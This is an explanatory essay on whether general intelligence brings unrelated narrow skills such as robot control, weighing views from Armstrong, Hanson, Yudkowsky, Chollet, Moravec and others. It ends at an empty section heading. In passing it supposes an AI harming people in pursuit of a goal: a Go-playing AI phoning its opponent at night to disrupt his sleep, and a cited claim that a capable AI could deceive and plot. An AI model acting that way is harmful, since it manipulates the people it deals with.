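# Does general intelligence bring mastery of unrelated narrow skills?

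## What exactly is being asked?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and act well across many domains, including ones the learner did not prepare for. A narrow skill is competence at one kind of task, such as recognising objects in a photograph or moving a robot arm. AI researchers disagree about how far general intelligence brings narrow skills with it. Some expect that an AI that reasons better than any person would also see and handle objects well, or would soon learn to. Others think that there are many such skills, that they have little in common with reasoning or with one another, and that each takes long, separate work to develop.

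Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of AI, suggested in a LessWrong forum post on 24 September 2013 that general intelligence and narrow skills may be less closely linked than people tend to think. The post, *Autism, Watson, the Turing test, and General Intelligence*, started from people with autism and from Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show Jeopardy!. Armstrong suggested that narrow skills might be so diverse that a "mid-level" general intelligence could not develop them very far. For example, an AI might have better social abilities than any human and still be unable to control a robot body or do decent image recognition. He thought a superintelligence "likely could" develop these skills, since general intelligence ultimately includes them, but that this "ultimately" may take a long time to come. He presented these ideas as thinking aloud and never defined "mid-level".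 Going by his example, he meant an AI that beats people in one domain and is at least passable in many others.

Armstrong ended with two questions. How likely is it that a general intelligence, above human level in some domain unrelated to AI development, will acquire high-level skills in unrelated areas? And are people making this much easier by building high-performance narrow AIs, whose programs such an intelligence could co-opt or copy?

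Excluding AI development matters because an AI that outdid human engineers at building AI could perhaps write itself a specialist program for any skill it lacked. In a 2014 post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Armstrong counted the possibility of an entity very good at programming specific sub-programs among the strong replies to his own doubts. The exclusion keeps the question on what general intelligence can do without building such programs.

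### Four claims inside one word

Saying that general intelligence "implies" skill at controlling a robot can mean at least four different things. Suppose someone connects a robot arm to an AI that reasons superbly but has never operated one, and asks the AI to put a cup on a shelf.

- The AI already has the skill. It puts the cup on the shelf at the first attempt, with no further training.
- The AI could acquire the skill eventually. Given enough data, practice, computing power and time, it would learn to move the cup.
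- The AI could acquire the skill quickly and cheaply. An afternoon of practice would do, or a few dozen dropped cups.
- The AI could get the same result by another route. It never learns to move the arm, but it runs a controller that somebody else trained, or pays a person to pick up the cup.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. One person can grant that the AI would eventually learn but expect it to break ten thousand cups first. Another can think it would learn in an afternoon but deny that it has the skill yet, much as a sensible adult who has never driven a forklift might learn quickly but should not drive one unsupervised today. Someone who thinks learning robot control takes a great deal of training may still expect the AI to use an existing controller, and someone else may reply that no existing controller is good enough.

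Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, treat much of this as a question of whether an agent must handle a task immediately, after a short period of learning, or merely at some point. They argue that handling a difficult task immediately is a matter of experience, while handling it in the very long run might take hardly any intelligence, because an agent that tried a vast number of possible solutions might find one that works. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows. If they are right, the claim that a generally intelligent agent would eventually acquire narrow skills is too weak to be worth much argument, since an unintelligent machine might also acquire them given enough time. The real disagreement is about how quickly a generally intelligent agent would acquire them and what resources it would need.

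Ignoring this distinction led to a recent dispute over whether the human brain is general. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk maintained that it is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) answer in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people can handle only a small fraction of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite. They don't concede that the brain could learn anything computable even in principle, but they consider that point irrelevant. Both sides could be right, since Hassabis and Musk are talking about what people could eventually learn and their critics are talking about what people can learn with limited resources.

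It can be hard to tell which claim a robot demonstration supports. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes using existing competence from acquiring new competence, and says that many unfamiliar situations require only the former. New learning becomes necessary when the robot's knowledge and available skills both fall short. So a robot that copes with an unfamiliar kitchen may have learned something there, or its existing skills may have been enough. If engineers have to redesign the system for each new task, the robot has not acquired new skills through its own general intelligence.

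A skill gained through a tool raises a different difficulty, which commenters discussed under Armstrong's earlier 2013 post *General intelligence test*. One commenter thought that any AI able to pass a verbal Turing test, in which a judge chats by text and tries to tell machine from human, could have a separate ball-catching program added. The reply was that observers could be sure the AI had general intelligence only if it had developed the skill without such additions. That seems right as a rule for testing intelligence, but an added program works just as well for someone who wants the cup on the shelf, and matters just as much to someone worried about what the AI might do with an arm.

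### What "general intelligence" means

The answer also depends on the definition, and researchers have offered definitions that turn the robot question into quite different questions.

For Legg and Hutter, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They also give a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that it can expect to collect in environment μ, on a scale that never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight of that environment in the sum, so simple environments count for most. (Nobody can compute K exactly, so the score is a theoretical yardstick which one can only approximate.)

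The formula averages performance across environments. Total failure in one environment lowers the agent's score by at most 2^(−K(μ)), which is minute for a robot arm in a cluttered kitchen because that environment takes a long program to describe. An agent could drop every cup and still earn a high score. Legg and Hutter work through the opposite case, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which plays superbly in one environment but earns a very low score overall. The definition therefore does not guarantee any particular complicated skill, and it is consistent with Armstrong's socially gifted AI that cannot use its hands.

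Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, separates intelligence from skill. He measures intelligence by how efficiently a system turns its priors (what it starts with) and its experience into new skills, over a stated scope of tasks, taking into account how far each task departs from what came before. The system practises on a task, receives feedback, and produces a "skill program", such as a controller for a robot arm. The tester then freezes that program and tries it in new situations. Even if the program performs well, the tester can't infer much about the system that produced it without knowing how much practice it had and how much the engineers supplied by hand, because developers can increase skill with either. OpenAI Five beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play, but within days of its public release, players well below champion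 level had found reliable ways to beat it.

Machine-learning researchers have a more common term for part of this, sample efficiency, which means how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Chollet's measure is similar, but it corrects for head starts.

On Chollet's definition, a system's intelligence never implies that it already has a particular skill. It does imply, more or less by definition, that the system can learn efficiently within the chosen scope of tasks, which leaves open what that scope contains and what the learner starts with. Robots are a difficult case. Chollet notes that human infants are born with reflexes, such as the grasping reflex of the palm, which help them take control of their bodies quickly. He sets these aside as too specific to be of interest, unless one wants to build an artificial human body, but getting an AI to work a robot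 arm is a very similar project. An AI could match a person on Chollet's measure and still need far more practice with the arm, because it starts without the equivalent of those reflexes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, begins by noting that people, unlike chimpanzees, learn an enormous range of domains that evolution never prepared them for. He describes the underlying ability as learning to model many domains and planning within and across them. A program that plays only Go can plan only moves on the board, but a more general AI trying to win might work out that its human opponent needs sleep and that a phone call at night would disrupt that sleep.

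Under this definition, robot control is one more domain to learn, so the definition almost implies that the AI would eventually learn it. It also almost implies that the AI could get the task done with a tool, because a planner that works across domains can treat its own clumsiness as an obstacle like any other and look for a controller or a person to help. How much effort the AI would need to become good with the arm itself is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how much mental work the different domains have in common.

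Other definitions leave less of the question open. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is then a superset of all narrow AIs, so by definition it can learn to control a robot. Yampolskiy accepts that people are therefore not general intelligences and that AGI is the same as superintelligence. Armstrong's mid-level general intelligence cannot exist under this definition. The definition settles the question, but we still don't know what a system somewhat cleverer than people could do.

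A definition can also settle the answer by listing the skills an AGI must have. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the breadth and depth of skill found in human cognition, which it divides into broad abilities and many narrow ones, including induction, associative memory and spatial scanning. A system receives a score between 0% and 100%, and 100% means AGI, so an AGI has every ability on the list by definition. Lists of cognitive abilities tend to leave out physical skills, though. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), which proposes a similar type of test, concedes that a system could score 95% and still lack motor control. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis of nine definitions, which concluded that physical abilities make a system more general but are not required for AGI. The same AI, unable to control its arm, may therefore count as AGI under one definition and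 not under another.

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether the system must already do the tasks or must be able to learn them, and by how wide the range of tasks is. If a definition requires the system to do the tasks already, then any AGI has every skill in that range by definition. Under a definition based on learning, an AGI can acquire those skills, but the definition usually doesn't specify the resources this would take.

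### Correlated abilities and kinds of model

Psychologists speak of general intelligence because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This pattern of positive correlations is called the positive manifold. Charles Spearman, who noticed it in the early twentieth century, proposed that a single general ability caused it. The g factor is the single statistical factor that summarises the correlations, and researchers still dispute whether it corresponds to a real cause. Chollet compares it with physical fitness. Tests of sprinting, swimming and basketball throws would also yield a general factor, but even the fittest athlete would be useless on the surface of Venus. Armstrong, in his 2014 post, called g a misnomer because it describes a correlation among human abilities and does not make people intelligent across all domains. It also describes differences among people,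 who share a body plan and a long evolutionary history. An AI shares neither, so its abilities need not correlate in the same way.

A correlation like this is different from transfer, which is improvement at one task caused by learning another. Good runners may often be good swimmers, but running practice won't teach anyone to swim. If training on written text made an AI quicker to learn to use the robot arm, that would be transfer, and it would be direct evidence about whether general intelligence makes unrelated skills easy to learn.

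Deep Blue was a specialist model, the normal type of AI when Armstrong wrote. Engineers build and train a specialist model for one task or a small family of tasks, though Deep Blue, being older, relied mostly on programming and search. Legg and Hutter remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. A general-purpose model is trained on broad data and used for many tasks; a large language model that also takes images is the familiar example. The two types can overlap. A vision-language-action model, which takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements, is usually a general-purpose model with further training for robots. This complicates the evidence, because a general-purpose model may both reason well and name objects correctly without either ability having produced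 the other. It may have learned to name objects from the millions of pictures in its training data.

If general intelligence makes unrelated skills easy to acquire, developers cannot count on an AI's present weaknesses to limit the harm it could do. An AI that can out-argue or out-plan people might soon be able to run laboratories and machines as well. If every skill needs its own long effort, the weaknesses may last long enough for people to notice the danger and respond, unless the AI's existing strengths are already enough to cause a catastrophe.

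## Why might each narrow skill need its own work?

Armstrong was speculating, and he said little about why narrow skills should be so hard to acquire. Other people have argued for something similar with more support. They point to how inventions accumulate, the long evolution of eyes and limbs, theorems about learning, and the fact that nobody can work out the friction in a particular robot's elbow just by thinking about it.

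### A mind as a box of tools

The economist Robin Hanson thinks intelligence consists mostly of a great many tools, few of them fully general. He defended a version of this view against Yudkowsky in a late 2008 blog debate, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They debated whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world within weeks. Hanson thought this very unlikely, and much of his case applies equally well to an AI learning to use a robot arm.

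In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of AI, Hanson says that most of the value in tools of every kind lies in the specific ones. He sees this in what people learn at school and at work, and in the advantages that companies and nations have over one another. A dentist needs to read and count, but most of her professional skill is useful only for teeth. Hanson sees a similar pattern in innovation, with many small improvements and a few larger ones. He gives the example of locomotives, where the performance of the best one available each year has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800. He also points to citations between research papers. The most cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and the distribution is the same in mathematics as in other fields, although mathematicians like to think that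 their subject rests on a few powerful results.

Hanson sees no reason for minds to be different. He says intelligence could be simple if it had ten pieces, but not if it had 100,000. He suspects that people expect about ten because they picture the mathematician John von Neumann and assume that about five things in his mind were better than everyone else's. Hanson prefers to look at insects. In 2019 he doubted that engineers could solve all the small, messy problems an insect solves, even with as much computing hardware as an insect has, because so much of its intelligence lies in doing many little things reliably in complicated surroundings.

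On this view, an AI that reasons superbly has some excellent tools but may lack one for moving an arm. Hanson recalls that people in the 1960s were sure a machine that could solve chess could do anything. He thinks they didn't appreciate how many kinds of tasks and obstacles there are.

One brilliant idea would not fill the gaps either. Hanson's historical example is Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood what computers could become long before most people did, and he meant his tools to help his team build better tools. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubts that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up among a large community of builders and users. "Some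 systems can just be a mass of details", Hanson wrote in a comment that he and Yudkowsky reprint, and mastering such a system requires mastering the details. He thought Watson, the quiz-show program, won because its builders had become better at combining many small contributions.

Yudkowsky answered that human intelligence looks like a handful of major systems working together rather than many small slices, much as the body has one heart rather than a hundred small ones. One species pulled ahead of the others in nearly everything, rather than twenty species each excelling at a different aspect of intelligence, and its brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of its size. He inferred that a fairly small change to the underlying machinery can produce many abilities.

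Hanson agrees that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture, but he attributes humans' greater abilities to culture. People became somewhat better at watching others, copying them, and controlling their own hands and voices. Past a certain threshold, this let them pass on what they had learned, and useful techniques accumulated over many generations. He says a person who grew up without that inheritance would not be much better off than a chimpanzee.

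Hanson may well be right about where human skills came from, but his account fits badly with the idea that every skill must take a newcomer a great deal of work. Any ordinary child can learn to knit, play chess, or sail, picking up in months what earlier people took centuries to work out. The tricks are specific and numerous, as he says, yet one learner can take up almost any of them once somebody else has invented them. An AI that can read what people have written is in a similar position, at least for skills people have put into words. They have written little about some others, such as how to move the fingers when picking up an egg.

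Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer than they sounded. In his 2011 summary, Hanson says that for Yudkowsky to be right, some insight into thinking in general would have to make an AI better than the whole rest of the world at "learning the vast ocean of specific knowledge" that it needs. Both believe an AI needs that much specific knowledge, but they disagree about whether any general ability could make it easy to acquire. Adding up the value of the tools that people already own does not settle that, because most of the value could lie in specific tools even if a single general ability produced all of them.

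Large language models have since provided a partial test. In 2008 Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. He told Yudkowsky that an AI would need a great deal of content, and that its builders would have to find a way to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows. The developers of language models did roughly that by training one fairly uniform architecture on an enormous quantity of human writing, without building separate modules for law, cookery and French. Hanson was right that content matters a great deal, but engineers could install much of it in bulk. He estimated in the 2019 interview that human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks very long.

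This is weaker evidence about skills that lack such a large body of writing, so a defender of Hanson can say that text was the easy case.

### Skills with a long history

The people who hoped in the 1960s that chess would lead to everything else were wrong. Computers came to play chess better than any person while robots still had trouble with stairs. Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that it is comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test or at checkers, and very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

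Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grabbing for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to leave fewer descendants. Natural selection had time to build large, efficient regions of the brain for sensing and moving, which hold what Moravec described as a billion years of experience of the world. He thought abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Selection has hardly had time to improve it, so people are not very good at it, and a machine can catch up with them without being very sophisticated. People misjudge which of the two is harder because recognising their mother feels effortless, unlike long division.

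Goldfeder and colleagues also conclude from the paradox that people's most innate abilities are those most critical for survival, and that these need not be simple. Yann LeCun, the Turing Prize winner who co-wrote that paper, had made the point more bluntly on a podcast, saying that computers mastered calculus decades ago but robots still can't do what any cat can, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Even Yudkowsky accepts much of the premise. During the 2008 debate he wrote that people know what they are seeing without knowing how the visual cortex works, and he blamed failures in AI on people underestimating algorithms that nobody can see.

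If Moravec is right, we should not expect excellent reasoning to produce sight and movement. It did not produce them in evolution, since animals could see and move long before any could reason abstractly. Human reasoning depends on those older abilities.

There is good reason to doubt how much the paradox predicts, though, because people usually support it with a few striking examples, which may be a biased selection. Plenty of tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as telling whether a room is dark, and plenty are hard for both, such as forecasting next year's share prices. People rarely mention these because they aren't surprising. Chess and walking are memorable because chess is hard for people but easy for computers, and walking is the reverse. To find out whether old skills are generally harder for machines than recent ones, somebody would have to list tasks without knowing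 how machines do on them, and then check how they do.

The order in which AI acquired its skills also fits the paradox only loosely. Vision evolved long before language, yet neural networks became good at naming objects in photographs during the 2010s, before any program could hold a sensible conversation on an open topic. Naming objects is admittedly only a small part of what animals use vision for, and one could defend the paradox on that basis. But if people decide which parts of vision count only after seeing which parts were hard to automate, the paradox doesn't predict anything.

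A skill's evolutionary age is also a poor measure of how much work it needs. Yudkowsky pointed out in the debate with Hanson that natural selection has nothing like insight. It repeatedly tries small variations on what already exists. Birds, for example, took far longer to evolve than aeroplanes took to invent. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution might correspond to a very long engineering project or to quite a short one.

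A difference in training data may also explain some of the gap between reasoning and robotics. People have written down an immense amount of their reasoning but have hardly recorded how hard their fingers press, so developers have had much more data on reasoning than on handling objects. To the extent that missing data causes the gap, developers could close it by collecting recordings. Moravec's explanation gives less reason to expect that recordings would be enough.

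Even taken at face value, the paradox supports a smaller claim than Hanson's. Moravec contrasts reasoning with perception and movement taken together. He gives no reason to think that catching a ball, folding a towel and climbing a ladder each need a separate billion years. If the old regions of the brain hold general knowledge about objects and forces, an AI that acquired the equivalent would have a start on all three. Acquiring that knowledge would be one large extra job, perhaps followed by many small ones for the individual skills.

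The paradox does show that the effort a task takes people is a bad guide to how hard it will be for machines. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns against two opposite errors in judging AI systems. One is to conclude that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence just because it fails at tasks that seem obvious to people, since very capable systems will sometimes fail at such tasks. The other is to assume that a system has broad abilities because it gets an excellent result on one kind of task, such as an IQ test.

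### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Some researchers think a fully general learner is mathematically impossible. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved for learning in the 1990s and later extended, with William Macready, to searching for good solutions. Roughly, no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems.

Suppose mushrooms are either red or brown and either spotted or plain, which makes four types, and each type is either edible or poisonous. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible ways to label the four types. A learner finds out the labels of three types and has to guess the fourth.

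| Mushroom | What the learner saw | Possible world A | Possible world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, spotted | Poisonous | Poisonous | Poisonous |
| Red, plain | Poisonous | Poisonous | Poisonous |
| Brown, spotted | Edible | Edible | Edible |
| Brown, plain | Nothing | Edible | Poisonous |

Only two of the 16 possible worlds fit what the learner saw. They differ only on the brown, plain mushroom, so whichever answer the learner gives about it is right in one world and wrong in the other.

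The same thing happens for any three labels the learner might have seen. There are eight possible sets of three labels. Each set leaves two possible worlds, and the learner's guess is right in one of them. Across all 16 worlds, the learner is right eight times, or 50% of the time. This holds for a superintelligence as well as for a learner that tosses a coin or always answers "poisonous".

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. They argue correctly that nothing could meet such a definition, because a method does well on some problems only by suiting those problems. But the theorem's average counts all 16 worlds equally, which is a very odd assumption. World A follows a simple rule that red mushrooms are poisonous and brown ones are not. In world B, every type is poisonous except the brown, spotted one. Most people would bet on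 world A, and in a world with regularities they would usually win.

In Legg and Hutter's formula, a world's weight halves with each extra bit needed to write down its rule. If the rule for world B takes three more bits than the rule for world A, world A gets eight times the weight of world B. A learner that prefers simple rules will then be right with probability 8/9, or about 89%, and a learner that prefers complicated ones will be right about 11% of the time. The first learner is now much better than the second because it makes an assumption that suits the world it lives in.

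The theorem therefore shows that every successful learner relies on assumptions, but not how many different sets of assumptions an AI would need for the skills that people care about. Perhaps one set would cover many of them. For example, objects tend to keep existing when nobody looks at them, nearby things affect each other more than distant things do, and small pushes mostly have small effects. Those assumptions help with both recognising a cup and lifting it. We have to look at the actual domains to find out whether they have enough in common, because the theorem averages over every conceivable domain. The theorem also applies to specialists, so a program designed for mushrooms still scores 50% if all 16 worlds are equally likely.

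Goldfeder and colleagues restate the argument in terms of energy. If a system spreads its finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero, and a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those. This version needs two assumptions that the theorem does not supply. The first is that there are infinitely many tasks, whereas a list of everything people do with their eyes and hands would be long but finite. The second is that energy spent on learning one task does not help with the rest, which is false if learning about cups also helps with bottles.

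### Whether people are specialists

According to The Decoder, LeCun said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense because people use it to mean human intelligence, which is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general," he said, "but it's simply an illusion." If he is right, then even people, the best example we have of a mind that picks up unrelated skills, are not general at all.

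He gives the example of chess, which he says people are terrible at because good play requires exploring a huge tree of possible moves and the brain lacks the memory. Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar point about Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best player in history. They argue that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, and not by any objective measure, because it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better than he does. On their account, people adapt superbly within the range of tasks they evolved to handle but cannot reach a high level outside it, and they fail to notice this because they compare themselves with one another.

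Demis Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would act well in every computable environment, and nobody claims that for the brain. Hassabis claimed only that the brain could in principle learn anything computable. He granted that the no-free-lunch theorem applies to some extent in practice, since any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. In response to the chess example, he said he was amazed that people could invent chess and jumbo jets at all, with brains that had evolved for hunting and gathering.

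The paper's answer, that real brains never have unlimited time and memory, is fair but limited, and chess is an odd choice of evidence for it. Evolution never selected for skill at chess, yet Carlsen learned to play well enough to beat practically every other person alive. His play is poor compared with the best possible play, but it is enormously better than that of someone who has just learned how the pieces move. LeCun's argument shows that a humanlike learner has limits, and that the limit in chess is low, but it doesn't show that such a learner is unable to acquire unrelated skills.

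Which of these matters more depends on what the skill is for. Armstrong asked about high-level skills, so a low ceiling would matter. But most people would say that an AI had learned to use a robot arm if it handled a cup as well as a waiter does, even if the laws of physics allowed it to do better.

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to biology and markets. A generalist organism has traits that suit several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them, and companies that fall short of what their market demands disappear. They argue that AI systems face similar pressure because users will neglect a model that is too expensive or too inaccurate at the job they need done. The argument is a good reason to expect specialist models to survive, since a system that concentrates on one task will often do it better than a general system that costs the same. It is a much weaker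 reason to think that the general system will be bad at the task or would have to learn it from scratch.

Their own proposal, however, suggests that each narrow skill might need less separate work. They want researchers to replace the goal of AGI with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, an AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also do useful things that people can't. They would judge such a system by how quickly it learns new tasks. To build it, they recommend self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting missing parts of its data, as a promising way to acquire generic knowledge. They also recommend world models, which predict what will happen next, partly because a system with a good world model might perform a new task without further training.

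Recommending these methods would make little sense if each skill needed long, separate work, because generic knowledge is worth having only if many skills can draw on it. LeCun and his co-authors seem to believe that an AI should end up with many specialised skills, and that a shared understanding of the world can help it learn each one quickly. Hassabis could accept most of that. Much of their disagreement is about whether to call a system "general" if it learns quickly across a very wide but limited range.

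### Facts that reasoning cannot supply

However general an AI is, it can't work out some facts about a camera or a robot arm by reasoning alone, because they are accidents of how the device was made. Two arms from the same factory differ slightly, and the AI has to measure them, or read someone else's measurements, to learn which has the stiffer elbow.

One can estimate how much information is missing. Imagine an arm with six joints, and suppose that five numbers describe each joint: its exact zero position, its friction, the play in its gears, the weight of the segment beyond it and the location of that segment's centre of mass. That makes 30 unknown numbers. Say the AI needs each of them to one part in 1,000, and that at the start every value is equally likely and tells it nothing about the others. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers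 are equally likely. The AI needs

30 × log₂(1,000) ≈ 30 × 9.97 ≈ 299 bits,

or about 300. Thinking harder cannot reduce this figure. The rule behind it, which Yudkowsky states in *That Alien Message*, on the website Read the Sequences, is that one extra bit of observation cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

But 300 bits is a tiny amount, less than a line of ordinary text takes up on a computer. Real measurements are noisy and repeat one another, but even if each sensor reading adds only a tenth of a bit of new information, the AI needs 3,000 readings, which a sensor reporting 100 times a second supplies in half a minute. The AI does have to move every joint in a variety of ways during that time, because it can learn very little about a wrist's friction while the wrist is still. Many tasks also need less precision. Putting a cup on a shelf might require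 each number only to one part in ten, since the AI can watch the cup and correct its aim as it goes, so about 100 bits would be enough.

All this assumes that the AI already knows the equations of motion for a jointed arm and only has to fill in 30 unknown values. Suppose instead that it assumed nothing and kept a table of how much force each position of the arm requires. With ten settings for each of the six joints, the table has a million entries. At ten bits each, that comes to ten million bits, more than 30,000 times as many as before. If the force also depends on how fast each joint is moving, and the AI allows ten settings for each speed, the table grows to a trillion entries.

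Real machines lie somewhere between these extremes. Textbook mechanics covers the rigid parts of an arm well, but it does less well with a cable that stretches, grease that thins as it warms up, or a gripper that closes on a wet sponge. As in the mushroom problem, the fewer assumptions a learner can rely on, the more it has to observe. General intelligence might help by finding the right form quickly, so the work a new physical skill takes depends a lot on how well a very intelligent learner could find that form from little data.

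Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence could get extraordinarily far from little data. His 2008 story is set on an Earth where the average person has an IQ of 140 by present standards. The stars begin to flicker, one every second, in a pattern of bright and dim that someone has clearly aimed at Earth. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, having delivered 4,194,304 bits. Physicists and cryptographers study the pattern for ten years before a second one arrives. By then they have a theory that the first pattern depicts objects in a five-dimensional space, and the first 128 bits of the second are enough to favour that theory over its main rival. From a handful of such pictures, they work out much of the physics of another universe.

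Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using what he saw efficiently. A superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam, he writes, would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. Yudkowsky accepts that a given amount of data limits what anyone can learn, but he thinks the limit is far higher than people imagine.

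titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied at length that the passage about the apple is wrong or at least misleading. The first frames do tell the AI a great deal. From two or three of them it might work out that there are solid objects, that they occupy three dimensions and that they can accelerate. But the gains shrink quickly, because each frame largely repeats the ones before it. Once the AI has seen 2,000 frames of an apple falling at a steady acceleration, the next one adds almost nothing. Counting bits can mislead for this reason. A 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on produces a lot of data and very little information.

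The frames also lack the evidence that would single out the right theory. In Newton's theory, two apples attract each other, but when they hang half a metre apart, a gentle breeze pushes on them several billion times harder than gravity pulls them together. A webcam will show both apples moving downwards and neither moving towards the other, which would seem to contradict Newton if you didn't know the Earth was below them. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he had to set up the experiment deliberately, with a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal illustrates the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics, made with software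 that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

To some extent, Yudkowsky and titotal are discussing different claims. Yudkowsky wrote only that the superintelligence would have general relativity on its list of hypotheses. titotal takes him to mean that the frames would give the theory a decent probability, and argues convincingly that they would not. A sufficiently inventive mathematician could write down Einstein's equations without any observations, but would need the right observations to tell the equations that describe the world from the many others that don't. titotal agrees that an AI could have discovered the laws of physics much faster than people did if it had the same experiments.

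An AI with a robot arm is in a far better position than one with a webcam because it can run experiments. It can lift the same cup full and then empty, or move one joint while holding the other five still, which is the kind of isolation that titotal says a webcam can't provide. Intelligence helps it choose the most informative movements, so it may need far fewer of them than a less intelligent learner would. But intelligence can't make the movements much faster, and some of what the AI needs to know, such as how the grip changes as the rubber on the fingers wears down, will only show up after weeks of use.

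## Why might general intelligence bring narrow skills with it?

People who expect general intelligence to bring narrow skills usually begin by comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two share about 95% of their DNA, yet only humans write software or fly to the Moon. Bees build hives by instinct and beavers build dams, but a person can look at both and imagine an enormous dam with a honeycomb interior.

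### The argument from shared subproblems

Yudkowsky turned this comparison into an argument about what different tasks have in common. He didn't number the steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Humans are far better than chimpanzees at learning a huge variety of domains, most of which evolution never prepared them for.
2. If those domains had no mental work in common, it would be a strange coincidence for one species to be better at all of them at once. So they must share hidden subproblems.
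3. Humans do better because their brains are better at these subproblems, whether through new algorithms, improved old ones, sheer size or something else.
4. A mind that was better still at the subproblems would therefore be better at all of the domains.

Yudkowsky illustrates hidden subproblems with an ancient Greek who knows nothing about the brain. To this Greek, captaining a ship and working a forge look like entirely different jobs. Most of what a captain knows about ships is useless for anvils, and someone trained with a spear can't simply switch to a sword and shield. A neuroscientist might notice that all these people carry out plans made of smaller plans, which Yudkowsky supposes is work for the cerebral cortex. They also correct their movements from moment to moment, which he assigns to the cerebellum. If human brains do both better than chimpanzee brains, humans will be better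 at sailing, smithing and fighting without having an instinct for any of them. He calls the example hugely oversimplified and says nobody knows how many such ingredients there are.

He also thinks people underestimate how much tasks have in common, because they can see the differences between a ship and a forge but can't see the mental work. The more the Greek learned about brains, the more similarity he would find. We don't know how brains do most of what they do either, so Yudkowsky infers that we should already expect more similarity than we can see. This isn't convincing, because learning more sometimes shows people that tasks have less in common than they thought. People in the 1960s who thought a chess machine could do anything had overestimated the similarity. So had the people Yudkowsky mentions who seriously predicted that superhuman Go would require general AI.

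Some pairs of skills are closer than others. Yudkowsky puts driving blue cars and driving red cars at one extreme, because an engineer would have to go to some trouble to build an AI that could do only one. He puts playing Tic-Tac-Toe and classifying pictures of cats at the other. Most of the pairs that people argue about lie in between, such as engineering and human psychology. Yudkowsky considers it plausible that an AI could, at a given moment, be superhumanly good at engineering but not very good at psychology. Reasoning and robot control presumably lie in between as well, but we can't tell where from this argument.

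Yudkowsky accepts that some tasks are beyond any general intelligence. A computer can quickly turn a text into a string of bits with a secure hash function, but nobody can recover the text from the bits except by guessing. For a 4,096-bit hash, that would take something like 2^4096 guesses, or about 10^1233. Yet anyone could pick a long random text, compute its hash, and write a trivial program that prints the text when given the hash. That program would solve a problem that no general mind small enough to fit in the universe could solve by thinking. Yudkowsky doesn't think this disproves general intelligence, since humans still learn far more domains than chimpanzees do.

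*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a LessWrong post, goes much further. It argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between, and that nobody could build an AI able to engineer nanotechnology but unable to deceive and plot. The post draws an analogy with computers. Any machine that is Turing-complete, which is a fairly low bar, can carry out every computation that any other computer can. Humans clear that bar too, at least with pen and paper, so in principle they can understand any system.

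The analogy supports less than the author wants, because Turing-completeness bears only on whether an AI could eventually acquire a skill. With enough extra memory, a 1980s home computer could in principle run a modern image-recognition program, but it might take years to process each picture, and somebody would have to supply the program. The author also allows that a new general intelligence might need time to develop its abilities, as *Homo sapiens* spent thousands of years hunting and gathering before building civilisations.

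### Clever individuals or accumulated culture

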